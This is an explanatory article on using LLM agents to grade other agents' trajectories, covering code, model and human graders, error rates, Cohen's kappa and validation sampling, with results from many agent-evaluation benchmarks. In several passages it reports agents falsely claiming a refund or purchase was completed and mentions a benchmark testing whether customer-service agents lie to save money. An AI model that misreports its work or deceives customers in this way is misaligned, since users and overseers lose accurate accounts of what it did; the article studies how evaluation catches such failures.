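# Using LLM agents to grade other LLM agents: how the graders are checked, what that costs and how far they can be trusted

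## What it means for one agent to grade another

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database query or a web browser, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and operate websites, and they want to know how often an agent succeeds before they rely on it. To find out, they need a grader, which examines each attempt and returns a verdict. The grader may be a person, a short program or, very often now, another LLM, sometimes with tools of its own.

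Developers use model graders largely because people read slowly. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a study of agents that operate web browsers, writes it as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o is an observation, r is the agent's written reasoning and a is an action. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) reports that its annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-support trajectory and 30 for a data-science one, even though a model had already marked the steps to look at. A popular test set for retail support agents has 115 tasks. Testing one agent eight times on each task produces 920 trajectories, which would take roughly 300 hours to read at 20 minutes each.

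### One refund, three graders

Suppose an online shop's support agent handles returns, and a customer wants a refund on a $54.04 water bottle. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before filing the return. The agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool and closes with "Done, your refund is on its way." That message is part of the trajectory. Whether any money is going back depends on an entry in the shop's database, which may not match the message. The tool may have returned an error that the agent ignored, or the agent may have refunded a different item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reserves the word "outcome" for the final state of the environment. Its example is a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation.

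A code grader is a program that tests for fixed conditions. For the refund, it can compare the orders database after the conversation with a correct version. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a benchmark for support agents, on this principle, and the water bottle example comes from one of its tasks. A language model plays the customer. The agent scores 1 only if the final database is identical to a prepared goal state and its messages contain the required figures, including 54.04. An agent that only replies "Done" therefore fails. But an agent that refunds without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, and Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

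Code graders also reject good work that their designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computations, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed several faults and ran it in a less restrictive framework. One fault was a check that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The refund benchmark has similar problems. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, lists among its limitations that even after revision it contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single correct end state.

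A model grader is a language model that receives the trajectory together with a rubric, the written criteria for the verdict. A rubric for the refund might ask whether the customer confirmed before the agent called the tool, whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and whether its statements matched the policy it had looked up. Unlike a string match, a model can answer these questions whatever words the customer used. However, a model grader cannot see anything the trajectory leaves out. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grader limited to the supplied text cannot inspect database records or workspace files, so an attempt can look complete in that text and still contradict the real state of the system. An agentic grader, which gathers its own evidence before it decides, could query the orders table itself.

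How much a grader's limited view affects its accuracy depends on the task. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared human verdicts on 120 attempts by agents that operate desktop software with those of a model grader and of code that read the application's state. The model and the code used the same checklist. The code matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the model on 95, as some attempts that narrowly failed looked right in the screenshots. The comparison favors code, because it covered only tasks for which somebody had been able to write an exact check.

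A human grader can read the conversation, open the database and decide whether "ok, whatever" counts as a confirmation. People also usually supply the reference label, the verdict developers use to check other graders. But human grading is slow, and graders disagree with each other. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked three experts to assess what three coding agents had produced on 55 software tasks. The first round took 58 hours, and pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Settling the differences took another 28.5 hours. On web tasks, Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label part of their data and found 89.3% agreement on whether the agent had succeeded.

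In practice, developers mix the three. Anthropic's illustrative evaluation of a refund agent has a rubric for empathy and clarity, a database check that the refund went through, a check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a limit of ten turns. Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where code cannot do the job, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

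### From word overlap to agents

Automatic grading of text began with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a translation or summary by the words it shares with a reference text. They cost little to run and give repeatable scores, but they work poorly on open questions, where two good answers may have few words in common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as the grader instead. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six chat models to 80 two-part questions and picked the better one. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Zhuge and colleagues then used an agent as the grader, which could locate and open the files that a coding agent had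 written, and compared its verdicts with their experts' consensus on 365 requirements. For OpenHands, one of the three coding agents, the agentic grader matched the consensus on about 90% of requirements and a plain model grader on 60% to 71%, depending on how much of the trajectory it received. Those results came from one small benchmark, and a later comparison of five agentic graders on shared tests, by You and colleagues, found the gains uneven. However, those tests mostly measured preferences between answers and gave little credit for seeking evidence.

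### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A grader can report the correct pass rate and still be wrong about many individual cases. When Zhuge and colleagues gave the plain model grader hand-collected trajectories from OpenHands, it passed 43.2% of the requirements and the experts passed 42.9%. These rates were close because the grader's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, but the grader and the experts agreed on only 71% of individual requirements. The agentic grader departed from the human consensus on almost 10% of requirements. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, states that its decisions differed from the human majority only 0.3% of the time, but that number is the gap between two pass rates.

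The remedy is to sort every verdict by what the grader decided and what the reference label was. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether tool-using agents keep to written policies, has a particularly stark set of counts. Human annotators disagreed on a single case, and the researchers compared the model grader with their shared verdict on the other 207. If a pass means "no violation", the cases fall out like this:

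| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 44 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| **Grader: fail** | 121 (false negatives) | 38 (true negatives) |

Four rates follow from the table.

| Rate | How to compute it | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall: the share of true successes that the grader passes | TP / (TP + FN) | 44/165 = 27% |
| Specificity: the share of true failures that the grader fails | TN / (TN + FP) | 38/42 = 90% |
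| Precision: the share of the grader's passes that are true successes | TP / (TP + FP) | 44/48 = 92% |
| F1: the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 88/213 = 41% |

This grader rarely missed a violation, but it flagged violations in 121 cases where people saw none. Judged only by precision, it would look excellent if compliance were the positive case. *PROBE* itself counts a violation as the positive case, which gives the same grader a precision of 38/159, or 24%. When a paper reports precision without defining it, readers have to find out which case it counts as positive.

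Whether wrongly passing bad work or wrongly failing good work does more harm depends on how the verdicts are used. *D3-Gym* (2026) used a model grader to filter tasks for a data set. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 48 of 52 outputs, and all four errors were rejections of good work, so precision was 1.00, recall 0.87 and F1 0.93. Losing a few usable tasks did little harm. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, has a similarly strict default grader. It passed 2 of the 56 trajectories that a majority of three people had failed, a specificity of 96%. Its passes are trustworthy, but its scores understate how well agents do. False alarms would be a bigger problem for a shop that used a grader to decide which refund conversations a person should review, because each one would take up the reviewer's time.

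Lù and colleagues compared rule-based and model graders on 1,302 web trajectories. The benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they missed over two fifths of the successes that experts recognised. The most precise model grader had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so it caught far more successes, but about three in ten of its passes were wrong. Its F1 score was higher, at 75.9 against 67.1 for the rules. A developer who plans to train a new agent on the trajectories that pass might still prefer the rules, because every false pass becomes a bad training example.

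Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, the grader passes 45 good attempts and 5 bad ones, so its precision is 90%. If a worse agent succeeds in 10 of 100, the same grader passes 9 good attempts and 9 bad ones, so its precision is 50%. Simple agreement misleads for a related reason. In Zhuge and colleagues' study, the plain model grader agreed with the experts on 84% of requirements for MetaGPT because MetaGPT, a coding agent, seldom met them, and a grader that rejects most work is usually right about an agent that usually fails.

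Filling in the table also requires labels for all four cells. To save time, annotators for Pisupati and colleagues read only trajectories in which a grader had flagged an error. They found that the best grader flagged the right step about 88% of the time and gave a sound reason about 65% of the time, but they could not tell how many errors it had missed.

### The cycle of checking

A rubric has to be tested and revised before the grader is usable. For the refund agent, a developer would draft the criteria, run the model grader on a sample of trajectories and have people label the same sample. Disagreements between the grader and the people show where the rubric is vague. For example, it may require "explicit confirmation" but leave unclear whether "sure, I guess" counts. The developer rewrites the criterion, grades again, and tests the revised version on labelled trajectories that weren't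 used in the rewriting, since a rubric can end up fitting the quirks of the cases that shaped it. The developer uses the grader on unlabelled trajectories only after this test. If the shop changes its refund policy, or a new model replaces the one behind the agent or the grader, the developer has to test the grader again.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tracks one grader's agreement with human labels as its design changed, and finds that agreement was consistently lower on whether the agent worked properly than on whether it reached the goal. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits video, moved from manual grading to model graders with periodic human checks. Anthropic holds that occasional human review is enough once the system is robust.

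All of this depends on the reference labels, which also contain errors. One of Zhuge and colleagues' three experts disagreed with the group's eventual consensus on nearly 24% of the requirements for one coding agent. A majority vote of the three differed from the consensus on only 6%, but the same three people had reached that consensus through debate. For *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an expert reviewed 30 trajectories that human annotators on Lù and colleagues' benchmark had marked as successes, and rejected 8 of them.

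The labels are not always independent of models either. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit that separates real agent failures from faulty checks and broken tasks, two language models first labelled 150 trajectories. People then reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed, and the other 46 kept the label both models had given. Models can also influence people's judgments. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had chosen differently, and in 34% of cases those people were willing to change their choice. Some of them were presumably right to do so. But if people correct the grader and the grader also sways people, their agreement alone cannot establish that either is right about the refund. A refund can at least be checked against an orders table, but there may be no such record for a research summary or a piece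 of advice, and then it is unclear what the grader can ultimately be checked against.

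## How an agentic grader reaches a verdict

The orders table settles whether the water bottle refund went through, but only if the grader can look at it. You and colleagues define two kinds of model grader according to whether they can. A fixed-context grader is a single function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item to grade, C is its context, J is the language model and ŷ is its verdict. In the refund example, x is the trajectory, which ends with "Done, your refund is on its way," and C contains the rubric and the shop's returns policy. The grader has only x, C and whatever the model learned in training.

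An agentic grader works in steps, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The starting state | The trajectory, the rubric and the returns policy |
| π | The rule for choosing the next action, given the state | The grader model and its instructions |
| a₀ | The first action | A query for the water bottle in the orders table |
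| Ω | Whatever carries out the action and sends back a result | The database |
| o₀ | The first observation | A row with the status "delivered" and no return on file |
| u | The rule for updating the state | Adds "no return on file" to the grader's notes |
| s₁ | The next state | s₀ plus that note |
| T | The step at which the evaluation ends | 2, after a second action that reads the refund tool's log |
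| g | The rule that turns the final state into a verdict | Fails any attempt without a return on file |
| ŷ | The verdict | Fail |

The symbol ~ means the grader draws its action from a probability distribution, so a second run on the same trajectory may begin with a different query. Ω depends only on the action, so the formula assumes that the database doesn't change while the grader inspects it.

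The rule π can be a fixed script, so the definition of "agentic" in You et al. includes a grader that always runs the same database query before deciding. It also includes a group of models that criticize each other's reasons and then score again. It excludes three copies of a model that score the refund separately and take a vote, because none of them uses what another has found.

### Selecting what to show

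A trajectory can contain hundreds of screenshots or tool results, so the developer first chooses which ones to show the grader. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), for example, the grader receives the task, every action with its web address and the agent's reasoning, a text outline of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. It answers separate questions about success, side effects, loops and how close the agent's path was to the best one. If the agent changed something halfway through and the last page doesn't show it, the grader can judge that change only from the list of actions and the agent's own reasoning.

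The agent's explanation is weak evidence, since an agent can be wrong about what it did. The grader in *EVIDENT* (2026) therefore starts by listing what the screenshots show, such as prices, dates and selected buttons. It is not yet allowed to decide whether the task succeeded. The agent's thoughts count as evidence only if the same information is visible on the screen. In later steps, the grader compares the list with the claims in the agent's answer.

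Giving the grader the full record avoids omissions, but the grader can overlook evidence when the record is long. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, collected 166 hours of recordings of people doing computer tasks, and the median item has 121 steps. To create failures, they paired each recording with the instruction for a closely related task. In one such item, the instruction is to create a logo with a triangle. The person draws a pentagon but recolors and exports it as requested, so most of the work looks right. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 received all 195 steps and passed an attempt in which the person had published changelog text that nobody had asked for.

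The format of the evidence also affects how well a grader works. In *AJ-Bench*, a test set for agentic graders, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave graders of office tasks screenshots, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both. Using both worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone worked best for Word documents. Shi and colleagues suspect that the extra input sometimes distracts the grader.

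### Splitting the rubric into checks

"Did the agent handle the refund properly?" combines several questions. In this step, the grader turns the rubric and the task into a list of separate checks, ideally with a place to look for each. For a refund, it might check the conversation for the customer's confirmation and the orders table for the return. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues argue that a grader becomes overloaded and gives coarse scores when it weighs every criterion in one pass.

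DevAI, the set of 55 software tasks that Zhuge and colleagues built for their 2024 study, comes with each task already split into requirements. One task asks for a program that hides text in images. Its first requirement is a script that follows a specified blog post, its second is that the images have the right resolution, and its third is that some of them contain the word "FUTURE". Each requirement after the first depends on the one before. If a requirement counts only when its prerequisites are also met, a grader's mistake on an early requirement carries over to those that depend on it. For the coding agent GPT-Pilot, the agentic grader's pass rate was 8.2 percentage points above the experts' when requirements counted separately and 10.9 points above when prerequisites also had to be met.

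A grader can also check the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to fix a neural network layer that was set to take 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent added an unrelated line elsewhere in the code. The grader read the whole file and traced the data flow around the agent's edit in detail, but never checked the layer's input size. Shi and colleagues classify this as a misread tool result, though the grader had also chosen the wrong target. Later steps rarely repair such an error because they work from the same list of checks.

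### Gathering evidence

The grader runs a check and gets back an observation, such as the row for the water bottle order. The observation is only useful if the environment is still in the state the agent left it in. Shi and colleagues rebuilt that state by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a separate copy for each trajectory, so that the grader could click around freely. A shop would need a snapshot of its orders table from the end of the conversation, since an employee might have issued a missing refund the next morning.

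Graders differ in how they choose their tools. Some follow a fixed rule, such as one database query per refund. Others search only when the supplied record leaves a claim unsupported. Some use each result to choose the next query, and a few provoke new behavior from the agent being graded. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader evaluates an agent inside a simulated world. It inspects the scene with read-only tools, plans a situation that would test the criterion, and writes down beforehand what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence.

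Most errors come after the grader has called a tool. Shi and colleagues sorted the failures of one agentic grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, by cause. Depending on the type of task, it misread a tool's output in roughly 40% to 67% of its failures and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 11% to 54%. It seldom picked the wrong tool, and it skipped a necessary call in almost none to 22% of its failures. The extremes of these ranges are uncertain because the office categories contain only 24 to 42 trajectories each.

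Graders can find some faults just by reading the trajectory, without using a tool, but may still miss them. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists two such faults: a call to a tool that doesn't exist and a call with the wrong values, such as the ID of a different bottle. In a test of how often graders miss faults, a grader that flags every trajectory will appear to catch them all, so *trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs faulty trajectories with clean ones and counts any flag on a clean one as a false alarm.

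### Recording and combining findings

After each observation, the grader updates its notes. It may keep the full result or a summary, which can omit important details. In the web search part of AJ-Bench, the pages were so long that the grader's own model summarized them first, and the grader worked from the summaries. Notes can also preserve mistakes. Zhuge and colleagues first gave their grader a memory of its earlier judgments, then removed it because one wrong judgment could lead to more.

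The grader needs a rule for combining its findings. In AJ-Bench's search tasks, an item passes only if every claim in it is correct, and a claim that the grader cannot verify counts as wrong. When every check must pass, the grader's errors on individual checks accumulate. Suppose a refund rubric has five checks, and the grader gets each one right 95% of the time on a flawless attempt, independently of the others. The attempt then passes all five with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the grader rejects nearly a quarter of flawless attempts. Averaging the checks would be more lenient, but a polite, well-explained refund of the wrong item could then pass.

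Groups of graders often discuss a case until they agree or stop changing position. You et al. warn that they may agree on something false and lose useful evidence from a minority. For example, if two graders have read only the chat and a third has queried the orders table, the first two can outvote the third despite its better evidence. For this reason, You et al. don't treat agreement or stable answers as a measure of how likely the verdict is to be right.

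A single grader can go wrong at this point even when it has all the facts. In one AJ-Bench task, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The grader found all seven pairs and considered whether both copies should have moved. It then accepted the agent's version as "defensible and consistent," although the official check rejected it.

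### Deciding when to stop

The number of checks, T, can be fixed in advance, or the grader can stop once it has enough evidence. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* combines a stopping rule with a budget. The grader gives its verdict as soon as the evidence for a criterion satisfies the rule. If the budget runs out first, a separate scoring step decides from the evidence collected so far.

A grader that stops too early can reach the wrong verdict. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit on DeepSeek-V3.2's turns, F1 rose on every type of task they tried. Most of the improvement came from the first increases, and Word and PowerPoint tasks gained the most from long checks. The recorded verdict can also contradict a correct finding. For a task that required a file called answer.html, the grader searched for the file, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the run ended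 after four turns with a recorded verdict of "pass". Shi and colleagues suspect that the grader ran out of budget before giving its final answer, or that the program that records verdicts extracted an earlier line.

More thinking between turns helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.72 with low reasoning effort, 0.76 with medium and 0.74 with high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 0.77 with or without its reasoning mode.

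### Order, length and repetition

Factors unrelated to the quality of the work can influence a verdict. When a grader compares two trajectories, it may favor one because of its position in the prompt. *BabelJudge* tests for this and other known problems of text graders when agents are being graded, including a preference for the longer trajectory even if the extra steps add nothing. It makes a worse copy of a good reference trajectory and checks whether the grader still picks the original. Developers can detect the effect of order more simply by running each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time.

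A grader that assesses one trajectory at a time has no first and second candidate, but length can still mislead it. In the recordings from which Shi and colleagues took their office tasks, successful attempts were usually shorter than failed ones, so a grader could have scored well just by passing the short ones. They deliberately picked some long successes and some short failures to break the link. (A model may also score its relatives' work too generously, which is a separate problem.)

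Verdicts can also change when a grader is run again. Shi and colleagues ran each grader three times and calculated 95% confidence intervals for its F1. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools, the interval ran from 0.81 to 0.83 on multi-step web research (156 trajectories) and from 0.67 to 0.99 on PowerPoint (42 trajectories). Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Verdicts can be unstable even when the interval is narrow, because a trajectory that flips from pass to fail may cancel out another that flips the other way.

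### The first study, on DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues designed their grader with eight modules and kept five. One maps the files in a project. Three others locate the relevant file, read it and retrieve passages from the trajectory. The last decides whether the project meets the requirement. They dropped the planning module because it was unstable and the search module because projects of a few hundred lines were too small to need it.

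They compared each grader with the experts' consensus:

| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model grader, no trajectory | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Plain model grader, with trajectory | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agentic grader, no trajectory | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agentic grader, with trajectory | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Average single expert | 89% | 85% | 86% |
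| Majority of three experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

With the trajectory, the agentic grader agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did, but less often than the majority vote of the three experts did. The plain grader did worse on MetaGPT with the trajectory than without it, because it passed more of that agent's work, which rarely met the requirements.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the grader's modules one at a time when grading OpenHands. The deciding module alone reached 65% agreement. Adding the map of files raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and locating the right file to 90%. The grader improved mainly by finding the right file. Retrieval from the trajectory added nothing further.

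The agentic grader cost $30.58 and took about two hours. The plain grader cost almost the same, $29.63, but took only 11 minutes. The three experts together spent 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues valued at $1,297.50 by assuming a wage of $15 an hour. Few machine learning experts work for that little, so the real saving was probably larger.

### Larger tests

Shi and colleagues' AJ-Bench tests graders on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web research, files and databases, and office software. When the graders had tools and access to the environment, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77, an average gain of 0.13. They also report an average F1 of 0.72 for agentic graders, but that is GPT-5-mini's score alone.

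Because of the expense, Shi and colleagues ran only these two models as agentic graders on the full set. They tried four more on three of the seven categories, and tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The software around the model also affected the results. When they rebuilt the grader in ReAct, a framework that requires written reasoning before every action, GPT-5-mini scored 0.51 on broad web searches, below its 0.61 without tools. A better model can make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without them, more than GPT-5-mini did with them.

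F1 makes some of these results look better than they are. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 database trajectories were successes, so a grader that passed all 100 without reading them would have an F1 of 94/147, or 0.64. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored 0.73 on this category, but it still passed 30 of the 53 failures. On multi-step web research, tools raised its sensitivity from 51% to 83% but lowered its specificity from 79% to 64%. It therefore missed more failures, which makes it less useful to a developer who wants to catch errors such as bad refunds.

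*AgentHorizon* avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a grader that passes everything scores 50%. On the harder of its two test sets, GPT-5.5's score rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could use tools, the best result of any grader. The score of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with freely available weights, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested both with and without tools on this set, four did better with tools and four did worse.

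Tools serve different purposes in the two benchmarks, which may explain part of the disagreement. An AJ-Bench grader can open the database or the document and find information missing from the trajectory. An *AgentHorizon* grader can only search the recording, so its tools change how it reads the evidence but don't provide any more. A model that handles tools poorly therefore has little to gain from them and may skip the screenshot that matters. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the models ran in different software and several received their screenshots in a merged format when they had no tools.

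### Why answer pairs hardly test evidence gathering

The comparison in which You and colleagues found no uniform agentic advantage also included three non-agentic graders, and it used RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Each item in these benchmarks is a question with two or more fixed answers, and the grader has to prefer the better one. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge (agentic) | Four other agentic graders | Three non-agentic graders |
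|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0 to 87.6 | 80.1 to 86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2 to 66.9 | 70.4 to 73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8 to 51.9 | 64.6 to 67.7 |

TIR-Judge, a model trained to run code while it grades, leads on the first two and falls slightly behind on the third. The other agentic graders mostly do worse than the non-agentic ones. You et al. took some scores from the original papers and produced the rest themselves. The graders also use different underlying models, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from tools.

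The bigger limitation is that the items are fixed pairs of answers with no environment behind them. If the refund were such an item, the grader would have to choose the better of two closing messages, with no orders table to query. Training on many examples of human preferences helps with that choice, and the non-agentic graders in the comparison have had such training. A grader that looks for evidence spends effort on a search that can't help it on these items.

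Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a grader can create evidence by running a calculation or code. TIR-Judge's lead on RM-Bench fits this. It scored 91.9 in mathematics, where the non-agentic graders scored 76.0 to 83.9, and 69.0 in code, where they scored about 56. For agents that act on the world, a fair test needs cases in which a success and a failure look the same in the trajectory and can be distinguished only by checking the orders table.

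## Checking the grader against human labels

A refund grader may query the orders table every time and still pass conversations in which the customer never confirmed anything. The shop's developer needs a validation study to find out how often this happens. The study compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on the same trajectories.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The developer first draws a random sample of the trajectories the grader will score in use. If the grader will score several agents, the sample needs to include all of them, because a grader can overrate one agent more than another. Lù and colleagues had experts and a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-4o assess attempts at WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted shopping sites, forums and similar websites. The experts passed 42.3% of the attempts by an agent that also ran on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by one that ran on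 Qwen2.5-VL. The grader passed 50.0% and 52.6%, so it ranked the weaker agent first. Checking the grader on the GPT-4o agent alone would have shown that its pass rate was 8 points too high, but not that it was 19 points too high for the other agent. The sample also needs a variety of tasks, because eight attempts at one refund task tend to go wrong in the same way and so reveal less about the grader than attempts at eight different tasks.

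Two people then label every trajectory separately. They shouldn't see the grader's verdict, since it may sway them, as GPT-4's reasoning did in Zheng and colleagues' study. Hiding the agent's name and score keeps its reputation from influencing them. They also need evidence that shows whether the agent completed the task. If they read only the chat, they and the grader may both believe a false message such as "Done, your refund is on its way", and their shared mistake will be counted as agreement.

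Before the two people discuss their labels, the developer records how often they agree, as a measure of how clear the rubric is. The two then discuss each difference and ask a third person about any they can't settle. Cases that stay doubtful can carry the label "unclear", and the developer can report the results with and without them.

The developer runs the grader only after this, with the same model version, instructions, rubric and tools it will have in use. They also need a fixed rule for handling output that the software cannot read. If the developer changes the rubric afterwards, the new version needs fresh labels.

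### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people label 100 refund conversations and the frozen grader scores them:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 76 | 10 |
| **Grader: fail** | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 86 of the 100. That sounds good, but people passed 80 of these conversations, so a grader that passed everything unread would agree with them on 80. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

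κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.86. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement two raters would reach if they handed out passes at their usual rates without looking at the work. People pass 80% and the grader passes 86%, so both would pass a conversation by chance 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time, and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time. This makes pₑ 0.716, and

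κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51

The grader achieves about half of the possible improvement over chance. A grader that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't show what kind of mistakes the grader makes. The grader passes 76 of the 80 good refunds, a sensitivity of 95%, but rejects only 10 of the 20 bad ones, a specificity of 50%. Developers can use these two rates to correct the pass rates that the grader reports. The specificity is uncertain because the sample contains only 20 bad refunds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, while the interval for sensitivity runs from 88% to 98%. Kappa itself could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.27 to 0.75.

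Kappa also changes with the agent's success rate. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if the agent succeeds half the time, but 0.59 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A fixed minimum such as 0.70 is therefore harder to meet when the agent rarely fails, and kappas from samples with different success rates are hard to compare.

### Finding enough failures

At the shop's failure rate, the developer would need to label about 500 random conversations to get 100 failures. It is cheaper to label equal numbers of conversations that the grader passed and failed, but then the results need weighting. Suppose the grader has passed 860 of 1,000 conversations and failed 140, and people label 50 from each group:

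| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **50 that the grader passed** | 44 | 6 |
| **50 that the grader failed** | 14 | 36 |

If the developer counts these labels without weighting them, specificity appears to be 36/42, or 86%. But each conversation from the first group represents 17.2 of the original 1,000, and each from the second group represents only 2.8. The grader therefore passed about 103 real failures and caught about 101, so its specificity is 49%. It is about as poor as the grader in the previous example, and looked better only because the two groups were sampled at different rates.

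### A large study of web agents

Lù and colleagues published *AgentRewardBench* in April 2025. They ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, producing 1,302 trajectories. Six experts who research web agents labelled each trajectory for success, possible side effects and repetitive behavior. Lù and colleagues reserved 196 trajectories for development and used the other 1,106 to test 12 model graders.

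None of the 12 graders had a precision above 70%. The published rates are enough to work out how many errors the best grader and the benchmarks' own rules made. Experts passed 295 of the 1,106 test trajectories, or 27%.

| | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 32 | 130 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Best GPT-4o grader | 106 | 50 | 86% | 0.66 |

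The rules and the grader agree with the experts almost equally often, but the rules err mostly by rejecting good work and the grader by accepting bad work. The grader's agreement is 86%, the same as in the refund example, but its kappa is higher because the pass rates here make chance agreement less likely. The sample contains 811 true failures, enough to estimate the grader's specificity of 87% to within about 2 points.

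The same grader did far worse on side effects. It flagged them in roughly 860 trajectories, including 66 of the 72 where the experts found them. A developer who relied on its warnings would have had to review most of the sample. A grader's accuracy therefore needs to be checked separately for each question in a rubric.

Lù and colleagues also examined some of the grader's mistakes. In one, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened an item in the wrong row of a page and claimed it was the right one, and the grader accepted the claim.

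The reference labels are less reliable than the study's size suggests. A second expert labelled only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena trajectories, which make up at most 100 of the 1,302. The 89.3% agreement on success comes from those trajectories. If both experts judged about 42% of them successful, kappa would be about 0.78. A single expert labelled each of the other trajectories, though the experts discussed ambiguous cases with each other. Newer models have also superseded all four that Lù and colleagues used, so the 70% ceiling on precision applies to graders from early 2025.

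### Validation studies from 2026

More recent studies test newer graders on much smaller samples. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grades every turn an agent takes on office, finance, travel and similar tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a model solve a puzzle when each copy sees only half of it, and a grader answers four yes-or-no questions about their conversation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether customer-service agents lie when the truth would cost the company money. Its grader decides whether the agent made a false claim.

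| Study | Sample | Annotators | Kappa, grader against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns from 25 tasks | 3 | 0.85 |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 conversations | 4 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | 60 dialogues in two sets of 30 | 2 | 0.82 |

The highest figure is for single turns. Wu and colleagues' grader, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Three experts scored the same turns after practising on five other turns. When the grader and the experts differed, their scores were at most one step apart in 87% of cases. The appendix gives a kappa of 0.87 for agreement among these three experts, but the main text reports it for the experts who wrote the first rubrics.

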